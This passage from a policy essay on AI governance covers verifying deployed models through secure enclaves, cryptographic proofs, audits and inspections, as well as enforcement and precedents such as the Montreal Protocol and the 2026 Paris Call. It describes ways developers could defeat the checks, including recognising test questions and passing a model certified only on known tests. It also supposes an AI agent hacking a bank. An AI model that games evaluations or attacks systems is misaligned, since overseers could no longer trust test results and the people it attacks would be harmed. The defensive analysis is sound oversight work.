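2. A verifier in London writes 1,000 new questions and publishes a commitment to them. The developer can no longer adapt the model to the questions, and the verifier can no longer adapt the questions to the model.
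3. Both send their material, encrypted, to a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The enclave hashes the weights and runs the test only if the hash matches the one in the log.
4. The enclave produces a record containing the hashes of the model and the test, along with the result, which is 4 failures in 1,000. It signs the record with a secret key built into the hardware, and the record goes into the log.
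5. The developer serves the model to clinics in Kenya from another enclave. This one also hashes the weights it has loaded, and stops if they are not the ones the verifier tested. It attaches a signed record of the hash to every answer.
6. Kenya's regulator sends a question from an ordinary clinic account. It checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key, and compares the hash with the one in the log.

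If the hashes match, the regulator knows the answer came from the model the verifier tested. The regulator learns this without seeing the weights, and the developer does not see the questions.

Companies often serve a compressed version of a model to save money, but compression changes the weights, so the hash no longer matches the original's. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave compress the model and sign a record linking the two hashes. This record proves where the smaller version came from, but not that it behaves the same way, so the verifier should test the version that clinics will use.

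Their prototype ran Llama 3.1, a small model, on Amazon's enclaves. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, and was about 100 times slower. If the 1,000 answers averaged 500 tokens each, the test would cost $29 and take about three days, which is acceptable. That price and speed would probably be impractical for serving millions of patients. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on suitable GPUs to cost about five times as much as normal use, but noted in 2025 that such enclaves could not yet extend across several GPUs, which the largest models require.

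The regulator also has to trust the hardware maker. Anyone who extracted the secret key from a chip, or a government that forced the manufacturer to hand over a copy, could sign false records. MIRI, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, says in its *Summary* (2026) that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. The parties could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, so that each government could rely on the one it trusts. But the weights and questions would then be in more places, and a fault in any one enclave could leak them.

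### Checking a model without trusting the chip

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It lets a developer prove that a particular answer came from running the committed weights on a particular question, without revealing the weights. The developer's computer breaks the calculation into small steps, proves each one and combines the proofs into one that anyone can check. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the final proof stays the same size however large the model is.

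Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own. Researchers are trying to reduce the work by proving one layer of the model at a time, as in *NanoZK* (2026), or by checking only random paths through it, as in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Other work, including *zkLLMPoT* (2026), is developing proofs of how a developer trained a model. For now, these proofs are more suitable for occasional checks on important answers than for every conversation.

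Random checks may be enough to catch a company that swaps models to save money. Under the scheme in *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company commits to its model, records the numbers behind each answer and gives the user a commitment to that record. An auditor later picks some answers at random and asks for proof. If the company used a cheaper model for one answer in ten, 30 checks would catch it about 96% of the time. The records take up about a kilobyte per token, so a service that produced a trillion tokens a day would add about a petabyte of records each day.

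A checker who has the weights can run the model again and compare its answer with the company's. *DiFR* (2025) does this while allowing for the small differences that arise between computers. People can already do this for open-weight models. For a closed model, the checker would have to work at a secure site where the developer had placed a copy.

Regulators with no special access can check a service's text for statistical signs that it has swapped one model for another. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested this on commercial services that offered two open-weight models. When a service used a substitute for 10% of its answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. At those rates, a regulator that tested 100 services, five of them dishonest, would catch three or four but could also flag six or seven honest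 ones. A positive result would therefore be a good reason to ask for stronger proof before imposing a penalty.

### Proving that the test took place as reported

The signed record in the Kenyan example also covers most of the third claim, because it ties the result to an exact test and model. The verifier cannot report 4 failures if the enclave counted 40. The record should also include the settings, which can change the result.

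A signed record can still mislead if the developer chooses which records to publish. A model with a 20% chance of passing a test has about a 99% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The log should register every attempt when it starts, so that outsiders can notice if a result is missing.

Luck and colleagues found a more serious weakness in many schemes. If the developer knows the test before committing to the model, the model can earn a valid certificate and still do much worse on new questions of the same kind. The cryptography works as intended, but it certifies only the score on the test questions. They recommend test data that is independent of both the model and its training, which is why the verifier in the example writes new questions after the developer has published the hash.

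Using fresh questions makes mutual recognition harder, because two countries are no longer running the same test. They could write a large private collection of questions together and draw a new random sample for each test. Results from different samples would be comparable within a margin of error, but the countries would have to keep adding questions as developers learned the old ones.

### Safeguards after release

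Many of a chatbot's safeguards are outside its weights, such as the instructions the company gives it, filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and staff who close the accounts of people who misuse it. The company could remove all of these without changing the hash of the weights.

The company could also publish hashes of its filters and instructions, but these safeguards need to change as attackers find new ways around them. A better rule would let the company make urgent repairs immediately, provided it logged each change and a verifier tested it soon afterwards. Changes to the weights should require a new test before release, because otherwise the certificate would describe a model no longer in use.

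Between these tests, people can check a hosted chatbot from outside. Testers in Nairobi might send it 100 new dangerous requests in Kiswahili every week and raise an alarm if it answers three or more. If the chatbot normally answers 0.5% of such requests, false alarms would occur about once every 16 months. If a change raised the rate to 5%, the testers would have an 88% chance of noticing within the first week. They should use ordinary accounts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest company might recognise test questions and treat them differently.

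None of this works for a downloadable model once people have copies. A hash can confirm that a copy matches the original, but someone who removes the safeguards has no reason to publish a new hash or report the change. Shavit also noted that people can run stolen or forbidden models on consumer hardware, and that policing everyone's personal computer would be unacceptable. The verifier therefore has to test these models with their safeguards removed before release.

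### Inspectors and employees

Technical methods still need people to install the sensors and check them for tampering. Countries can do this by inspecting each other. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the US was keeping to the same limits. This required no central inspector, but it depended on both governments wanting it to continue. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its part in the last of the treaties in 2023.

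An inspector checking whether the other side is obeying AI rules might also learn other secrets, such as how its best models work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests installing single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where the results can be analysed without revealing secrets. According to the paper, governments could verify the use of AI in data centres this way within a few years if they made a serious effort. A small country with no frontier developers could still join by sending inspectors or nominating experts.

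Employees can report things a sensor would miss, such as an order to turn off a filter after the inspectors leave. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and close to ready, but doubt how well they would work if only a few loyal people knew about a violation. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%, compared with 18% if only 20 know. Hidden sites tend to be small, and small sites are the hardest to detect through either whistleblowers or satellites.

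Reporting a violation to a foreign government could also be treason. An agreement would have to list the facts that employees may report, let employees report them confidentially to a joint body, and forbid retaliation.

### What is ready in 2026

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Whom one must trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Where declared chips are | The location and size of data centres | Chip makers and whoever keeps the register | In use for a small share of chips |
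| Power and network monitoring | Whether a known site is doing undeclared work | When the site is busy, and roughly what kind of work it does | Whoever built and installed the devices | Experiments and pilots |
| Signed hardware records and enclaves | Which model and test ran, and with what result | Hashes and results | The hardware maker | Prototypes, with doubtful security against states |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That an answer came from the committed model | Almost nothing else | The designers of the proof system and its software | Research, and very slow for large models |
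| Running the model again | That sampled answers came from the claimed model | The weights, to the checker | The checker | Usable for open-weight models |
| Mutual inspection | What is at a site during the visit | Equipment, layout and perhaps trade secrets | One's own inspectors | Familiar from arms control, but no AI treaty provides for it |
| Protected reports by staff | What insiders know | Whatever they report | The employee and whoever protects them | Could begin soon |

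The methods work best in combination, because they fail for different reasons. A state that forged hardware signatures would still have to falsify the power-meter readings and keep its staff quiet. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, but that people will be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

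Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects from 2026 that take this research from proposals to equipment. Amodo, a hardware company, is combining network monitoring with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies would gain from a market for these tools, so the published failures will be more informative than the companies' own assessments.

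If one side designed a verification device alone, the other would not trust it, however well it worked. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, called for research and development that both countries could trust. It found that some verification mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more testing.

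### A valid proof of the wrong test

Even if every device worked perfectly, a government could learn only whether a developer had followed a rule as written. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to show separately that a technical rule addresses the danger it is meant to prevent. MIRI adds that the science of evaluating AI is at an early stage, so a secure test of the right model may still fail to measure what the model can do.

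Better cryptography cannot close this gap, as the case of the pregnant woman with a fever shows. The London verifier's 1,000 questions might include hers, with "see a doctor the same day" as the correct answer. The hash would match, the signature would be valid, and Kenya's regulator could be certain that the chatbot had passed. The midwife in the woman's village would not doubt that the test took place, but she would think it had counted a dangerous answer as safe, because the doctor is a day's journey away.

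Confidential testing can make such a mistake harder to see. The prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built releases only one overall result from the enclave. In the earlier example of simulated attacks, the average met the limit even though attackers often broke into systems with old software. If an enclave reported only that average, nobody outside could discover the danger. Governments therefore have to decide before the test begins which groups need separate results.

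The same technology could give communities more control over the evidence. In an enclave, Te Hiku Media could run its private Māori speech test on a company's model without sharing its elders' recordings with the company or receiving the model's weights. Anyone could then confirm that the score came from that test and that model. A government relying on the score would still want someone it trusted to listen to the recordings and check the grading, and Te Hiku could decide who gets that access.

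## Responding to breaches without a central enforcer

Kenya's regulator might discover that the chatbot in its clinics no longer runs the model that the London verifier tested. No international body can fine the developer on Kenya's behalf, but the clinics can stop buying the service, Germany can stop accepting the developer's certificates, and patients can sue if the substitute model harmed them. These responses will deter a developer if they are actually carried out and together cost it more than it gains by cheating.

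A government can also break an agreement, for example by letting a local developer release a model that fails the common requirement. Penalties on the company may not persuade that government's officials, who may even admire the company for resisting foreign pressure. Countries therefore need ways to respond to each other as well as to developers.

### What separate authorities can do

| Response | Who can use it | Against whom | Main weakness |
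|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Any government, testing institute or verifier | Developers, verifiers and governments | It works only if customers or voters care |
| Fine, or order to correct a model | A regulator | Companies with assets or customers in its territory | A company may prefer to leave a small market |
| Loss of recognition | Governments that accept each other's tests | Laboratories, verifiers and the governments that approved them | Somebody has to pay for new tests |
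| Exclusion from public purchasing | Ministries, hospitals, schools and cities | Developers and resellers | The buyer needs an alternative |
| Exclusion from a market | National governments and the EU | Developers | It does not remove copies that people have already downloaded |
| Cutting off chips | The few countries that control the supply | Governments and developers | The target may build its own |
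| Liability | Injured people, through the courts | Developers and companies that use their models | Cases are slow, and the company may be unable to pay |
| Insurance terms | Insurers | Developers | Insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe |
| Shared incident alert | Developers, testers and governments | Nobody, since it warns other possible victims | Companies may hide incidents if reporting them brings penalties |

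*International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new international bodies, mentions export controls on chips as a way for one country to affect AI governance everywhere. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands have the power to cut off chips, but nearly all other countries, including Kenya, do not.

Under Elinor Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions, penalties should start low and grow. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite similarly advised regulators to usually begin with persuasion, while making it clear that harsher measures would follow if persuasion failed. Kenya might privately give the developer 14 days to restore the tested model, then warn the public and other governments, then suspend new contracts, and finally bar the company from the market. A developer that had made an honest mistake would probably fix it within the 14 days. If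 the new model was recommending dangerous drug doses, though, Kenya should suspend it at once and discuss the reasons later.

Withdrawing recognition is often the most practical response for governments that recognise each other's tests. If Germany finds that a Kenyan laboratory passed a faulty model, it can retest other models the laboratory has passed until the laboratory corrects its methods. The laboratory will take this threat seriously because retesting protects Germany. But the threat means little to a government whose certificates no other country uses.

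A lawsuit can deter a breach only if the victims have a good chance of winning. Suppose a breach saves a company $30 million and causes $100 million in damage, but the victims have only a 20% chance of proving their case. The company's expected cost is $20 million, so it still profits from the breach. Victims in Nairobi may also need an American court to enforce a Kenyan judgment if the developer has no assets in Kenya. Liability is an even weaker deterrent to catastrophes, because a company that would go bankrupt after $50 billion in damage has nothing more to lose if the damage is ten times greater.

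Insurers can charge a careless developer more, or require a particular safeguard, before anyone gets hurt. This works only if governments make insurance compulsory and insurers are willing to sell it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI harms from general liability policies. Insurers have good records of car crashes but almost none of catastrophes caused by AI, so governments might have to cover the largest losses or make developers share them.

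Incident alerts limit the damage from a breach and can trigger the other responses, but companies may not report incidents if each report brings a penalty. American aviation has had a partial solution since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA instead of their regulator, and those who report an accidental violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty. AI developers could get similar protection for prompt reports of honest mistakes, but not for concealment or for ignoring an earlier warning.

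### When repeated dealings keep a rule in force

Governments that expect to deal with each other for years may obey a rule because they don't want to lose the benefits of future cooperation. Game theory gives an exact condition for this. Suppose several countries agree on a safety limit, and each decides every year whether to enforce it against its own developers:

- *R* is what a country gets each year if everyone complies.
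- *T* is what it gets in a year when it secretly breaks the rule and the others comply. *T* is larger than *R*, perhaps because its developers sell more.
- *P* is what it gets each year if the agreement has collapsed. *P* is smaller than *R*.
- *d* is how much next year counts compared with this year, between 0 and 1.
- *q* is the chance that the others detect a breach in the year it happens.

If the others detect a breach, the agreement ends permanently. A country that always complies gets *R* this year, *dR* next year, *d*²*R* the year after and so on, which adds up to

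*R* / (1 − *d*).

A country that breaks the rule once gets *T* this year. From next year it gets *P* with probability *q*, or *R* if nobody noticed. The total is

*T* + *d*[*qP* + (1 − *q*)*R*] / (1 − *d*).

Compliance is at least as good as a breach when the first total is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − *d*) / (*d*(*R* − *P*)).

The same condition holds for a country that plans to break the rule every year until someone notices.

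If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the chance of detection must be at least 0.11 when *d* is 0.9, 0.25 when *d* is 0.8, and 0.67 when *d* is 0.6. If *d* is below 0.5, even certain detection is not enough. So patient governments can manage with rather poor monitoring, but impatient ones need very good monitoring.

Doubt that the agreement will last has the same effect as impatience. If *d* is 0.8 but there is a 25% chance each year that an election or a war will end the agreement anyway, each year's benefits count only 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, as much as those of the year before. The chance of detection must then rise from 0.25 to 0.67. An agreement that one president signs and the next may abandon therefore needs much better monitoring than a stable one.

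This reasoning fails if a single breach does irreversible harm, because the formula includes the offender's gain but not the harm to everyone else. If a country lets a developer publish a model that helps people make a pathogen, ending the agreement afterwards will not recover the copies. The offender may also expect a permanent advantage. If *d* is 0.8, a breach worth more than 11 would benefit the offender even if the others were certain to detect it, and a government that thought a secret training run would give it a decisive military lead might well value it that highly. For such harms, models have to be checked before release.

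It also fails if the others won't carry out their threat to end the agreement. Doing so would reduce each one's payoff from 3 to 1 a year, so they would be tempted to accept an apology instead. Suppose *d* is 0.8 and the chance of detection is 0.4, above the required 0.25. If the offender thinks there is only a 50% chance that the others will act on a breach they detect, it faces an expected 0.2 chance of punishment, which is too low to deter it.

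Ending the agreement would be an especially strange penalty for breaking a safety rule, because countries would respond to one unsafe model by allowing more of them. A single false accusation would also end the agreement. If the chance of one were 5% each year, the agreement would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 years.

A temporary penalty that falls only on the offender avoids most of these problems. Suppose the others suspend a country's certificates, and it loses 2 a year while everyone else goes on complying. If *d* is 0.8 and the chance of detection is 0.5, the expected loss from a three-year suspension is 1.95, slightly less than the gain of 2 from a breach. The expected loss from a four-year suspension is 2.36, which is enough to deter a breach. A falsely accused country could return when the suspension ended, or sooner if it won an appeal.

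### Ozone, aircraft and nuclear plants

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned people's trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Separate authorities provided much of this accountability in aviation, nuclear energy and the treaty that protects the ozone layer, but each was also backed by some central authority.

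The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed out might have attracted factories from those that joined, so the treaty required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it obeyed the limits. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that this threat was credible because members benefited from carrying it out, as it kept production from moving abroad. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer trading partners for these chemicals.

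Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. The treaty's trade measures were only part of the reason, because manufacturers also developed substitutes. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors later helped pay to close its factories.

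Atmospheric measurements revealed one serious breach. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell without a trade ban. The central authority was the regular meeting of all members, which could decide whether a country had complied and suspend its privileges. National customs officers enforced the bans.

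A 1944 aviation treaty requires countries to accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crews if the issuing country meets minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes those standards. Since 1999 it has also audited how well national regulators apply them, but it cannot ground an airline. Governments enforce the standards by controlling which airlines may land. The FAA, the American regulator, stops airlines from opening new routes to the United States if their home regulator falls short of ICAO standards, and the EU publishes a list of airlines it bans.

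In 2015, after an ICAO audit found serious problems in how Thailand certified its airlines, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published a red flag against Thailand in June, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its airlines apply for new certificates. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore Thailand's rating until 2025. Each government used the same audit and decided for itself how long to keep its restrictions.

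This is probably the best of the three models for AI, because a shared audit gives small countries evidence they couldn't afford to collect and lets them choose their own response. But ICAO mainly checks whether a country has a working oversight system, and a country can do well on that check and still approve a dangerous aircraft, as the United States did with the 737 MAX. Better aircraft and navigation also contributed a lot to the improvement in flight safety since the 1990s, so the audits don't explain all of it.

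After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives when they meet. The companies' shared insurer charges more for plants with bad grades. Joseph Rees's book about this system, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry.

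Owners of American nuclear reactors also have a financial reason to care about each other's plants. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the law makes the owner of every reactor contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. A similar pool among AI developers would give each one a reason to object when a competitor cut corners on safety. It would also give large developers an excuse to exclude small competitors, so a public body should decide who may join.

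Plants have become more reliable since INPO began its work. By the industry's figures, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO wasn't responsible for all of this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, tightened its rules over the same period. Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest that peer inspection was weak by itself. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner didn't make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's directors to change the company's management, and its two top executives left.

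| Record | What separate authorities did | Central authority behind them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Banned trade with non-members and reported on their own use | The meeting of members, with a common fund | Universal membership and a phase-out of nearly 99% |
| Aviation audits | Restricted airlines from countries with weak oversight | ICAO for standards and audits; national governments for landing rights | Thailand and others reformed, but the audits did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes |
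| Peer inspection of US nuclear plants | Graded each other and charged bad performers more | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, but the inspectors could not fix Peach Bottom alone |

In all three cases, a recognised body could officially declare a breach, which made it harder for an offender to dismiss a penalty as a rival's trick. Such declarations are also the least intrusive part of central enforcement, and countries could adopt them for AI while keeping the power to decide how to respond. They would still need someone with legal power over the developer, as there was in the nuclear industry.

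Enforcement is also harder for AI than for these industries. Customs officers can inspect a barrel of chemicals and airports can turn away an aircraft, but neither can stop someone from downloading a model. A landing ban is more like a ban on a hosted chatbot, and the chemical ban is more like a limit on chips.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a declaration about frontier models. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). So did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and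 security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omitted Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

The day after the meeting, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The missing US signature matters even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, because the US government has the most direct legal power over these American companies.

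The signers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared repository. Developers promise to install ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The signers also want rapid alerts about serious incidents, but they commit only to exploring whether a new mechanism for sharing those alerts would help.

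These are sensible aims, but the Call sets no deadlines, common limits or penalties. Developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company can say that evaluation is not appropriate in its case. In the formula, *q* is close to zero because two signers could disagree about whether the same refusal was a breach. The French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. The published versions also differ. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas for immediate results, and the version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification.

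The signers could make parts of the Call enforceable without waiting for a treaty. For example, they could agree that a developer must report any break-in by its models to every signing government within 72 hours. They would have some chance of detecting a breach, because a victim or an employee might reveal an incident that the developer had hidden, and a fixed deadline would make a late report easy to identify. The Network of government testing bodies, which the Call mentions as a way to make results more comparable, could record late reports, much as ICAO publishes red flags. Each government would then choose its own response. A small one might stop renewing its contracts with the developer.

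In a video message on 23 November, Macron proposed a stronger measure, under which companies would have to agree to the Call's principles to get access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members, and it could have a similar effect as more countries joined. Suppose a company would have to spend $50 million a year to meet the Call's duties and earns $5 million a year in each signing country. With nine signing countries, it would stay out and lose $45 million a year, but with eighteen it would sign, because exclusion would cost it $90 million a year.

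However, a signature is the wrong condition for market access while the principles are so vague, because a company could sign and change nothing. A passed test or a record of prompt incident reports would be a better condition. France, Finland and the Netherlands would also find it hard to impose the condition alone, since the EU sets most of the rules for its single market. The European Commission could help as a central authority, because the AI Act lets it fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This includes Google and Meta, whether or not they sign the Call.

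Excluding a large developer would also hurt its customers. Hospitals that depend on its model would lose a service, and their complaints might persuade the government to give in. Governments could make the threat more believable by starting with new public contracts, where buyers can still choose another supplier. If the developer were Anthropic or OpenAI, the signers would have to be willing to penalise a company whose support had made the Call look important.

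### A global framework within a year

Guterres made his own proposal on 23 November at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he called on countries to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks that included everyone and had independent oversight. The UN's own news service, republished by allAfrica, quotes him as asking countries only to "begin discussions" on one. The second request is much weaker, because governments could meet it without producing a framework.

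The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help applying these measures. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. None of these elements is a penalty, but together they could do for AI roughly what ICAO does for aviation, which is to set minimum standards, check how well each country applies them and publish the results. Governments could then decide which countries' certificates to accept.

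Countries can negotiate a treaty within a year, as they did with the Montreal Protocol between December 1986 and September 1987. But scientists had warned about CFCs since 1974, and governments had already agreed on a general ozone treaty in 1985. AI governance has less to build on. *International AI Institutions* cites a similar objection by a scholar named Roberts to copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments. The UN's scientific panel on AI has only just started work.

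An AFP report in The Express Tribune calls international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. In September, American executives agreed with President Trump to follow a voluntary code of conduct, which suggests his government would resist binding limits. UN Secretary-General Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and countries had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. The parts of regulation that require least of the two powers, such as a common form for reporting incidents, therefore have the best chance of being ready within a year. The UN could start with those and leave stricter limits to a smaller group of countries, provided others could join later on the same terms.

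A wide membership is still valuable for countries that had no voice in earlier talks. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's July dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that a developer should have to pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale".

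Barbados could require a kill switch in its own contracts without anyone else's permission, although it would have more bargaining power if it bought AI services jointly with other Caribbean countries. The switch would protect Barbadians from a faulty chatbot in their own hospitals. It would not stop an agent in a Virginia data centre from attacking the bank, because the agent can run without Barbadian customers. In that case, Barbados would need the developer's government to order a shutdown, and it would need a source of compensation that its own courts can reach. It could require every developer that sells to its public bodies to keep insurance or a deposit in the country, but a developer with no Barbadian customers could ignore the requirement.
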